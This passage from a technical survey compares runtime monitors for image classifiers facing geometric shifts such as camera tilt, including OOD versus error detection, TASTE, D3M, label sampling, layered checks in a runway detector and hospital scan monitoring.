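The junction classifier trained on augmented pictures, randomly tilted by up to 20 degrees. If those pictures are the reference set, a frame tilted by 15 degrees is in distribution and one tilted by 40 degrees is out of distribution. The classifier can label either frame correctly or incorrectly.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | A bus tilted by 15° gets the label "bus" | A cyclist tilted by 15° gets the label "empty road" |
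| Out of distribution | A bus tilted by 40° gets the label "bus" | A cyclist tilted by 40° gets the label "bus" |

A perfect OOD monitor raises an alarm for both frames in the bottom row, while a perfect error monitor raises one for both frames in the right-hand column. The two monitors give different results for the cyclist at 15 degrees and the bus at 40 degrees.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores every alarm twice, once for whether the image was OOD and once for whether the alarm stopped a wrong label. An alarm about the bus at 40 degrees meets only the first criterion, because the system throws away a correct label.

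One study tested an input monitor, an internal-state monitor and an output monitor on a small convolutional network. It scored performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a system that is always right, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. On normal CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier alone scored 0.74. When the system discarded every label that a monitor flagged, the score fell to between 0.53 and 0.64. On normal traffic signs, it fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

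The monitors also performed poorly on rotated photographs. The internal-state monitor, which used Henzinger and colleagues' boxes, flagged every rotated CIFAR-10 picture but also every normal one. The output monitor flagged 19% of the rotated pictures and 32% of the normal ones. The input monitor's published figures are hard to interpret because they show 71% detection, no false alarms and a correlation of 0, a combination that is possible only if the test contained no normal pictures. Badly chosen thresholds may partly explain the monitors' generally poor results. Ferreira and colleagues set the input monitor's threshold for each class at that class's average reconstruction error, which many normal pictures will exceed.

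### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's job is to reject the classifier's wrong labels, so researchers should stop judging monitors by how well they detect OOD images.

One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends, whereas a given label is usually either correct or incorrect. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and found that at one level, accuracy had dropped by about 13% but the classifier still labelled more than 80% correctly. Whether those pictures are OOD depends on where someone sets the boundary. The same is true of pictures from a camera that tilts a little further every week.

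They also measured how far the two goals differ in an experiment. They combined each of three normal image collections with nine OOD sets: three with unfamiliar classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. Since they knew which pictures were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In most of the tests with unfamiliar classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. In the tests with altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct labels.

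These losses arise because the classifier still labels many tilted pictures correctly. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 normal pictures, and a test adds 10,000 pictures of unfamiliar classes, which it always gets wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches the 10,000 errors on unfamiliar pictures and misses the 500 on normal ones, so it catches about 95% of all errors. Now suppose the test instead adds 10,000 tilted pictures, and the classifier labels 80% of them correctly. The detector flags all the tilted pictures, so it catches 2,000 errors but discards 8,000 correct labels, and it still misses the 500 errors on normal pictures.

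The share of missed errors therefore depends on the mix of pictures. Once a bracket slips, every frame is tilted, so a perfect OOD detector flags every frame and misses no errors. For the junction camera, the 8,000 discarded labels are the more serious part of the objection. Guérin and colleagues did not test rotations or translations, so the size of this loss under a real tilt is unknown.

They then compared six existing monitors and found that the rankings depended on the goal. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it was not clearly ahead at catching OOD pictures. Building the boxes without the training pictures that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of alarms were justified either way. This supports Henzinger and colleagues' practice of using only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

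Later work has adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the image is in distribution. Dario and colleagues classify monitors for errors separately from monitors for unfamiliar inputs, and they call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors.

A strong signal also does not necessarily mean serious harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests models for tabular data, describes four datasets on which five shift detectors all reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 although accuracy had not measurably fallen. A fall of less than 4.84 percentage points did not count as measurable, so a small loss could still have occurred.

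### Why report a harmless change?

The argument for detecting only errors is strongest when the operator can only use a label or discard it. The traffic office can also send a technician. A bracket that has slipped by 5 degrees may well slip further. If the classifier is still accurate at 5 degrees, an error monitor should not raise an alarm until the tilt is large enough to cause wrong labels. An alarm at 5 degrees gives the office time to prevent them. It also alerts the office when the tilt has moved the far lane out of the picture, in which case the label can be correct for the frame but useless for counting traffic.

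This defence applies to changes that can get worse or that someone can repair. It doesn't apply to a permanent change that the classifier handles well, such as the shift in viewing angle that Rabanser and colleagues detected in photographs of objects.

Nobody can observe a classifier's errors without labels. Guérin and colleagues consider it easy to score monitors on errors, which is true before deployment because research datasets come with correct labels. After deployment, a monitor can only measure signals that tend to accompany errors, such as low confidence or unusual activations. Guérin and colleagues accept that the methods are the same under either goal and that only the scoring differs.

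The upside-down camera above the conveyor belt is an example of this limit. If the classifier reads every inverted digit as it appears on the screen, every label is wrong for the parcel company but would be right for a program that transcribes the screen. The images, activations and outputs are identical in the two cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish 0% accuracy from 100%. Any method for detecting errors without new labels therefore needs a further assumption, usually that the correct label for any given image has not changed.

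Guérin and colleagues are right about how developers should compare monitors before deployment, but that doesn't mean an operator should ignore a tilt that hasn't yet caused errors. They also suggest a definition that suits a fixed camera, in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This is close to the definition of a harmful shift, and it makes sense only for a group of images.

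### Weighting a change by the classifier's sensitivity

Kozyra and Reinert designed their method, TASTE (Task-Aware Stein operators), to respond to a change in the images only as far as the change affects the classifier. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 grey values, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The training pictures form a cloud of points, and tilting the pictures moves the cloud. The classifier's probability for a label changes quickly when a point moves in some directions and hardly at all when it moves in others. TASTE gives a large score if the cloud has moved in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive, and a score near zero if it has moved at right angles to such a direction.

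Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label for the picture $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast this probability changes with each pixel. As before, $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the distribution in deployment. Write $u(x)$ for the gradient of $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$, which points towards pictures that have become more common. The score is

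$$S = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\,u(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\,\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over new pictures. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives the overlap between them, which is zero if they are at right angles. The minus sign affects only whether the score comes out positive or negative.

An operator doesn't know $q$, but under mild conditions the same score can be written without it inside the brackets:

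$$S = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\,\Delta f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\log p(x)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, which measures how the sensitivity changes from place to place. The software computes the bracket for each new picture and takes the average, which is zero if nothing has changed. Computing the bracket requires $\nabla \log p(x)$, the direction in which a picture would become more typical of the training data, and a separate neural network has to learn this from the training pictures. Because that network is imperfect, the software subtracts the bracket's average over held-out training pictures.

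Kozyra and Reinert first tried the method on pairs of numbers instead of pictures. In training, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the task is to predict $x_2 - x_1$. For a model that computes exactly $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$, the gradient is (−1, 1), $\Delta f$ is 0 and $\nabla \log p(x)$ is $(-x_1, -x_2)$, so the bracket works out as $x_1 - x_2$. Now move the whole cloud by ten units:

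| Direction of the move | New average of $(x_1, x_2)$ | TASTE score |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers rise together | (7.07, 7.07) | 0 |
| One rises and the other falls | (7.07, −7.07) | 14.1 |

The cloud is equally far from the training data both times, so a monitor that measures only how unlikely the new points are would react equally. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small neural network on this task, and its errors and TASTE score both peaked when the cloud moved in the direction the task is most sensitive to.

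A high TASTE score means that the change matters to the classifier's output, which is a reason to suspect errors but not proof of them. In the example, the exact formula $x_2 - x_1$ scores 14.1 in the second row, even though it never makes an error, however far the cloud moves. The trained network made errors there because its training data did not include such values.

### Digits and photographs

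The test on MNIST digits is the best evidence for the method. Kozyra and Reinert padded each digit from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels, trained a convolutional network, and then either translated the digits or rotated them by up to 90 degrees. Translations left the accuracy and the average TASTE score flat. Rotations lowered the accuracy and raised the score, and the two changed closely together. Likelihood scores from density models didn't distinguish the harmless translations from the harmful rotations.

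The test was favourable because the empty margin kept every digit in view and the network's design provided most of the insensitivity to translation. The network averages each filter's responses over the whole picture before assigning a label. The reported score was also an average over many digits.

Results on photographs are much weaker. CIFAR-10-P applies 11 kinds of perturbation to CIFAR-10 photographs, and Kozyra and Reinert used it to compare TASTE with nine other single-image monitors. The average AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, with TASTE at 0.60. Six of the perturbations are changes such as noise, blur, snow and brightness. The other five are geometric in the broad sense:

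| Perturbation | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Translation | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Scaling | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Shear | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "Tilt" | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, and is unrelated to the energy that FoCAL computes. The benchmark uses "tilt" to name a category separate from rotation.

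TASTE averages 0.63 on the five geometric perturbations and 0.57 on the other six, a difference that does not show in the low overall averages. Rotation is the easiest of the 11 to detect, but the simple energy score detects it better than TASTE does. TASTE has the lowest FPR95 for rotation of the five monitors in the table, but that rate, 73%, is still far too high for judging single pictures. Averaging over a window would help. By the same calculation as for the aerial photographs, rotation would move the average score of 50 independent pictures by about 4.7 standard deviations of that average.

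Guérin and colleagues' criticism applies to this comparison too. The AUROC measures how well a monitor recognises perturbed pictures, so a monitor that correctly ignores a harmless translation gets a worse score. The table shows that TASTE isn't an especially good OOD detector for geometric changes, but not how well it detects errors on photographs, which is what the method is for.

TASTE is also slow, taking 122 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on a powerful graphics card, compared with 6 for the softmax confidence. That time excludes $\Delta f$, which took too much computation to estimate with 1,000 classes. The software needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't monitor a classifier whose supplier returns only labels. Kozyra and Reinert also acknowledge that they have no simple way to check whether the learned model of the training data is good enough. They add that their mathematical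 guarantees concern averages and don't make the verdict on any single picture reliable.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other researchers try to estimate the accuracy itself. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which developers have labelled pictures from the training distribution and unlabelled pictures from deployment. They use the labelled pictures to train a model that predicts how well the classifier performs, then apply that model to the unlabelled ones.

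The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9, and the confidences are accurate, about 90 of the predictions are correct. This estimate is too high for rotated digits because networks are overconfident on them, as Kompa and colleagues' coverage figures showed.

Some methods are designed only to detect whether performance has deteriorated, which is easier than estimating accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (2025) is one example. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), another method, by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), trains a second model to estimate the classifier's errors and tracks those estimates over time.

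Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement instead. Their method, D3M, gives the classifier a last layer that produces a range of plausible class scores for each picture instead of a single set. It then works as follows:

1. For a window of pictures, the software draws many alternative sets of labels from these ranges.
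2. It counts how often each alternative set differs from the classifier's own labels and keeps the largest share.
3. It does the same for many windows of normal pictures, and raises an alarm if the new share is higher than, say, 90% of the normal ones.

D3M would raise an alarm if, for example, the most divergent set disagreed with the classifier on 14 of 50 frames (28%) and the largest disagreement stayed below 20% in 90% of normal windows. This rule assumes that the alternatives still agree after a harmless change, because the training data still clearly determines the answer, but can disagree after a harmful one, which moves the images to a region where several answers fit the training data.

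Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image collections on which classifiers are known to do worse, one of newly gathered photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes and one of tissue slides from different hospitals. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the share of runs in which each method raised an alarm:

| Method | New photographs, 10 and 50 pictures | Tissue slides, 10 and 50 pictures |
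|---|---|---|
| Test on softmax probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |
| D3M | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |

Detectron, an older disagreement method, needs the original training data and further training every time it runs, while D3M needs neither once it is in use. D3M also raised few alarms compared with the other methods on hospital records whose distribution changed over the years without much loss of accuracy. However, its results varied considerably between runs, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. Nguyen and colleagues did not test geometric changes. D3M would probably fail on the inverted parcels, because every plausible last layer would classify an upside-down 6 as a 9.

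### Reproducing the change on old frames

The office can imitate a geometric change, unlike most other shifts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing an observed shift on older labelled data and measuring the model's performance there. The method separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, because the two affect a model differently and only faults can be repaired. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the performance estimates.

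At the junction, an alarm could come from a change in the population, such as a strike that halves the number of buses, or from a fault, such as a slipped camera bracket. If a tilt sensor reads 15 degrees, the office can rotate 1,000 labelled frames by 15 degrees, crop them to avoid black corners, and run the classifier on them. If accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, the office knows roughly how far to trust the classifier's current labels, and that straightening the camera would recover about 12 percentage points. This estimate doesn't account for anything the tilt has brought into view, such as a shop window full of reflections, and its accuracy depends on that of the measured angle.

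### Labelling a small sample

The most dependable check is to have someone label a few of the new frames. The office must first decide how much loss it will tolerate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if the running average of the error exceeds its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the classifier is normally 95% accurate and the office wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 80%. A member of staff labels 40 randomly chosen frames, and the office treats five or more wrong labels as evidence of a fall. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the chance of reaching this limit is

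$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{40}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{40-k}.$$

The chance is 4.8% when $e = 0.05$, so the office rarely concludes that a working classifier is failing. The chance rises to 92% when $e = 0.20$. The labelling takes less than seven minutes at ten seconds per frame.

Smaller drops in accuracy take many more labels to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% about as reliably takes roughly 220 frames, and detecting a fall to 93% takes about 1,200. A sample of 40 frames also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the classifier gets eight of them wrong, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 90%. The sample has to cover different hours, as the monitor's own windows do. It should also come from after the alarm, since the window that triggered the alarm may have been unusual by chance.

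Unlabelled frames can make the accuracy estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with an automatic guess for every frame and uses the few labelled frames to correct the average guess. Suppose the classifier's average confidence is 0.91 on 1,000 unlabelled frames and 0.90 on 40 labelled frames, but it is right on only 80% of the labelled frames. Confidence is then too high by 0.10, so the corrected accuracy estimate is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. This improves on using the 40 labels alone only if confidence tends to be higher when the classifier is right. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to true-positive and false-positive rates, including under covariate shift.

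Random sampling works for a camera that tilts every frame. In the phone service, one picture in a thousand arrives sideways, so a random sample of 40 has a 96% chance of containing no sideways pictures. The staff there should instead label the pictures that the monitor flagged. Those labels can show whether the classifier fails on sideways pictures, but not how accurate it is overall.

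## Using several monitors together in a deployed system

Every monitor described so far misses some geometric changes. An operator could run several monitors so that each covers changes the others miss, but each one adds false alarms.

### Three checks in sequence

Dario and colleagues propose three kinds of check, which run in a fixed order:

1. A *domain check* tests whether the operating conditions lie within the operational design domain. It applies fixed rules, such as a limit on the camera's angle, to the image or to readings from other sensors.
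2. A *distribution check* compares the image with the training images, without using the model.
3. A *model check* looks for signs of an error in the model's activations or outputs.

Suppose the junction camera's specification allows 10 degrees of tilt and the developers trained the classifier only on upright frames. A frame tilted by 12 degrees fails the domain check, while one tilted by 8 degrees passes it but should fail the distribution check. If the classifier labels a cyclist in an ordinary upright frame "empty road", only the model check has a real chance of catching the mistake.

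The model check comes last because it needs the model's computation. The domain check comes first because developers usually collect training data to cover the design domain, so an image from outside the domain should also be unlike the training data. In practice, the training data and the design domain can differ considerably. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 training images with their own specification, only 64% met it, and they removed the rest before training.

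Model checks include the box monitors, confidence thresholds and ensembles described earlier, as well as *consistency checks*, which look for implausible predictions. If the junction classifier reports a bus in one frame, an empty road in the next and a bus again in the third, the middle label is probably wrong. These checks don't need correct labels, but someone who knows the application has to write them.

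### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tried the sequence on a vision system for landing aircraft. The model had to draw a box around the runway in a picture taken during the approach, which is object detection rather than classification. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio.

The domain check used three measurements of the aircraft's position and three of its attitude. It allowed roll (sideways lean) and yaw of up to 10 degrees either way, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. The measurements came from data stored with each image; on a real aircraft, satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply them. They describe the aircraft, not the camera, so the check would not detect a camera that slipped in its mount during level flight.

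The distribution check used brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount. The model check was a box monitor on the features just before the detector's output. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place.

Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all test images:

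- *Safety gain* is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

If the model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 5 of those 20 and 15 of the other 80, the safety gain is 0.05, the residual hazard is 0.15 and the availability cost is 0.15. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate. The last column of the next table can be calculated from the other three.

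| Checks in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Domain and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
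| Distribution and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement one another, because the combined gain of 0.097 is not far below the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. But checks that discarded images at random would also catch different errors from one another. The last column shows that the selection improved little. The three checks rejected 41% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. With the box monitor alone, which rejected only 11%, the detector was wrong on 18.1% of the rest.

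This comparison is somewhat unfair to the domain check because the table counts some correct rejections against it. The check's purpose is to enforce the specification. If the specification forbids landing by camera at a roll of 12 degrees, the system should reject an image taken at that roll even when the detector happens to find the runway.

A majority vote, which rejects an image only when at least two of the three checks fail, would have been a poor choice here. It would reduce false alarms, but the overlaps in the table imply a safety gain of about 0.025 and an availability cost of about 0.058. The box monitor alone catches more errors, with a safety gain of 0.040 and nearly the same availability cost.

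### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left the position and attitude data unchanged, so the domain check could not detect any of these changes. These are the results at the greatest strength:

| Corruption | Error rate | Distribution check: gain, cost | Model check: gain, cost |
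|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.605, 0.395 | 0.204, 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.616, 0.384 | 0.130, 0.154 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.284, 0.433 | 0.083, 0.104 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.281, 0.666 | 0.080, 0.090 |
| Noise | 0.816 | 0.816, 0.184 | 0.047, 0.085 |

The distribution check added little on normal images. Under strong brightness, defocus blur and noise, it rejected every image and so caught every error. In strong fog, the detector was still right on about 71% of images, but the check rejected nearly all of those too. The box monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise. An operator therefore has much more reason to run both checks if they expect sensor faults than if they expect mostly normal images.

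This test included no rotated or translated images. Only the domain check measured roll, and its results combine roll with five other quantities. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three checks discard too many correct results to be used in a safety-critical system.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault model that classifies photographs of welds. The monitor checks brightness and blur, the two properties the developers and Renault considered most important for accuracy. In an independent test on 11,000 images, it detected 90% to 100% of medium and strong disturbances, depending on the type. But 21% to 32% of its alarms were false, raised on images with little or no disturbance.

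Kaakai and Raffi suggest combining checks of different signals with checks over time. They argue that one wrong label rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, but a run of wrong labels may coincide with another fault. They therefore propose monitoring the current image, the recent past and the trend. For example, if a camera has tilted 8 degrees and sags another half a degree each week, it will pass a 10-degree limit in about four weeks, and a trend monitor could report this in advance. They had no results yet for the past or trend monitors.

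### Evidence from hospital scans

Radiology departments receive images in different orientations because patients lie, sit or stand, and staff can store a scan on its side. Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise whether a chest X-ray is upright, upside down or turned to the left or right (*Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*). They tested it on 87,510 existing X-rays from another institution, not in live use. They report an accuracy of over 99.9% in their results but 99.3% in their discussion. A hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day would see at most one mistake a day at the higher accuracy and about seven at the lower.

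Both figures are far better than those the general-purpose models achieved on photographs rotated by quarter turns. But the network can give only four answers, so it can't report a tilt of 12 degrees. Relying on metadata alone is also risky, because the stored tags gave the wrong projection (the direction in which the beam passed through the chest) for 3.3% of the study's X-ray images from the test institution.

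Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, simulated a hospital that received 100 CT slices a day. Normal slices were cross-sections of the body, and unusual ones showed it from the front or the side, so they differed in viewing plane, not in rotation within the picture. At most 1% of slices were unusual in the first month, and 3% to 5% were in the second.

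To detect such a small change, Zamzmi and colleagues used a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day. If $x_i$ is the average anomaly score on day $i$ and $\mu_0$ is its normal value, the running sum is

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k).$$

The allowance $k$, often half a standard deviation of the daily score, keeps chance variation from building up in the sum. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, commonly four standard deviations. If a change raises the daily score by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about half a standard deviation a day and triggers an alarm after about eight days on average. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single day's score is more than three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days on average, but the chart produces roughly twice as many false alarms as that rule.

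In the simulation, CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-standard-deviation rule raised one almost as soon, on day 34, but not on most of the following days. Both methods used features from a network trained on labelled examples of the unusual slices. That network identified about 98% of them individually, whereas an autoencoder trained without orientation labels identified 1.4% at best. The quick alarm therefore depended on knowing in advance what kind of change to look for.

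Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, combined three monitors on real chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. This too was a simulation, because they ran stored scans through two commercial AI products. The input monitor reduced each scan to 27 numbers and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the average. It flagged 78 of 898 scans at one trust. The threshold lay just above the 90th percentile of the same scans' distances, so it was bound to flag slightly under a tenth of them, and the count is less informative than the reasons for the flags. Of 66 flagged scans in the published breakdown, 43 showed a badly positioned patient. Some of these faults may look like a rotation of the picture, but rotating the picture won't correct the scan if the patient has twisted away from the detector.

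The output monitor used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each finding, adjusting for the patient's age and sex. It raised alarms for three findings from one product and one from the other. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance, since they ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts. They did not test what a hospital should do after an alarm.

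They also cite monitoring of AI in clinical use at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. They describe this work as covering issues such as data drift, failures and how staff use the AI, without singling out rotation.

A deployed classifier can also fail for reasons that an orientation check would miss. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a hospital. Possible causes included different scanners and a lower share of abnormal scans (27.9%, down from 48.4%). Measuring performance doesn't fully replace monitoring the images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that a classifier's performance was a poor indicator of whether its input data had drifted.

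### What regulators ask for

According to Dario and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency supports monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which a component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including environmental and geographical limits. The definition sets no limit on roll or tilt, so developers have to choose and justify one, as Dario and colleagues did with 10 degrees.

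Luis and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that hospitals still have little practical guidance on which measurements to track for medical devices and how to organise the monitoring, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for what. The paper by Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, is a research proposal and imposes no requirement on manufacturers. A hospital that wants an alarm for rotated scans therefore has to set its own limits.

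### A camera that slips by 12 degrees

Suppose the bracket at the junction slips and the camera rolls by 12 degrees. The specification allows 10 degrees, and the developers trained the classifier on random tilts of up to 20 degrees. Nobody has run this exact test, but the earlier experiments suggest what each monitor would do:

| Monitor | Likely reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt sensor on the camera housing | 12°, above the limit of 10° | Yes, at once |
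| Tilt sensor on the pole | 0° | No |
| Four image statistics | Small changes, within the normal daily range | Probably not |
| Edge directions, compared with upright frames | Lamp posts and walls lean by 12° | Probably, after a window of frames |
| Classifier's confidence | Little change, because training covered this tilt | Probably not |
| Box monitor built from augmented frames | Activations mostly within their recorded ranges | Probably not |

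If the housing sensor raised an alarm but the confidence and box monitors didn't, that would suggest that the camera has moved and the classifier is still classifying correctly. It wouldn't prove this, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. The office would get this combination of readings only if it ran all the monitors on every frame. In the strict sequence, the domain check would reject each frame at 12 degrees, so the later checks would never run. Running the monitors in parallel takes more computation but gives the staff more evidence about the fault.

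Hodge and colleagues advise developers to plan the response before deployment, including what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to fix the problem. At the junction, the office could mark all new labels as provisional as soon as the alarm sounds. To assess the impact, it could test the classifier on rotated old frames and on a small labelled sample of new ones.

Whether to go on using the labels depends on the error rate $e$ and on two costs. Let $C_w$ be the cost of acting on a wrong label and $C_d$ the cost of discarding a correct one. Using the labels is cheaper than discarding them all as long as

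$$e < \frac{C_d}{C_w + C_d}.$$

If using a wrong label does nine times as much harm as discarding a correct one, the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. The office could keep using the labels until a technician arrives if the error rate at the new angle is 7%, but at 15% it should correct the images, ask a person or stop.

The staff can correct the images in software if they know the angle and the important parts of the scene are still in view. But rotating a frame back by 12 degrees leaves empty corners. The largest upright 16:9 crop that avoids them keeps only 55% of the original area, and the far lane may well lie outside it. Filling the corners with black keeps more of the scene, but the classifier may do worse on these frames unless it was trained on similar ones. The office should also measure accuracy on the corrected frames. Automatic canonicalization, which searches for the most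 typical view, is unnecessary when a sensor gives the angle.

Asking a person suits a small number of images. If someone labels one frame every ten minutes and spends ten seconds on each, the 144 frames take 24 minutes a day. Nobody can label 25 frames a second. A person who checks the classifier's labels may also grow less critical over time. At one of the two trusts, Luis and colleagues found that readers' agreement with the AI rose over ten sessions; their model implies an increase from about 70% to about 83%. They had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether readers had learned when to trust the product or had stopped questioning it. The office could find out which is happening with its own checker by mixing in some frames with known labels.

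Retraining makes sense if the new angle is permanent, for example because the pole now carries a sign that blocks the old view. If the bracket has slipped, straightening the camera is usually better, because retraining takes longer and the developers would also have to refit the output and internal-state monitors.

Stopping is the right choice when the error rate is too high and the other remedies would take too long, if something else can take over. The traffic office can leave a gap in its counts for a day, but an aircraft on its final approach can't pause, so its crew needs another means of guidance before the system rejects the camera's images.

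Once the technician has straightened the camera, the staff should confirm that the readings return to normal and reset any cumulative chart, because it still includes the deviations from before the repair. They also need to keep the frames and readings from the incident long enough to investigate it. Luis and colleagues could report input and output monitoring for only one of their two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and nobody extracted the other trust's data before it expired.
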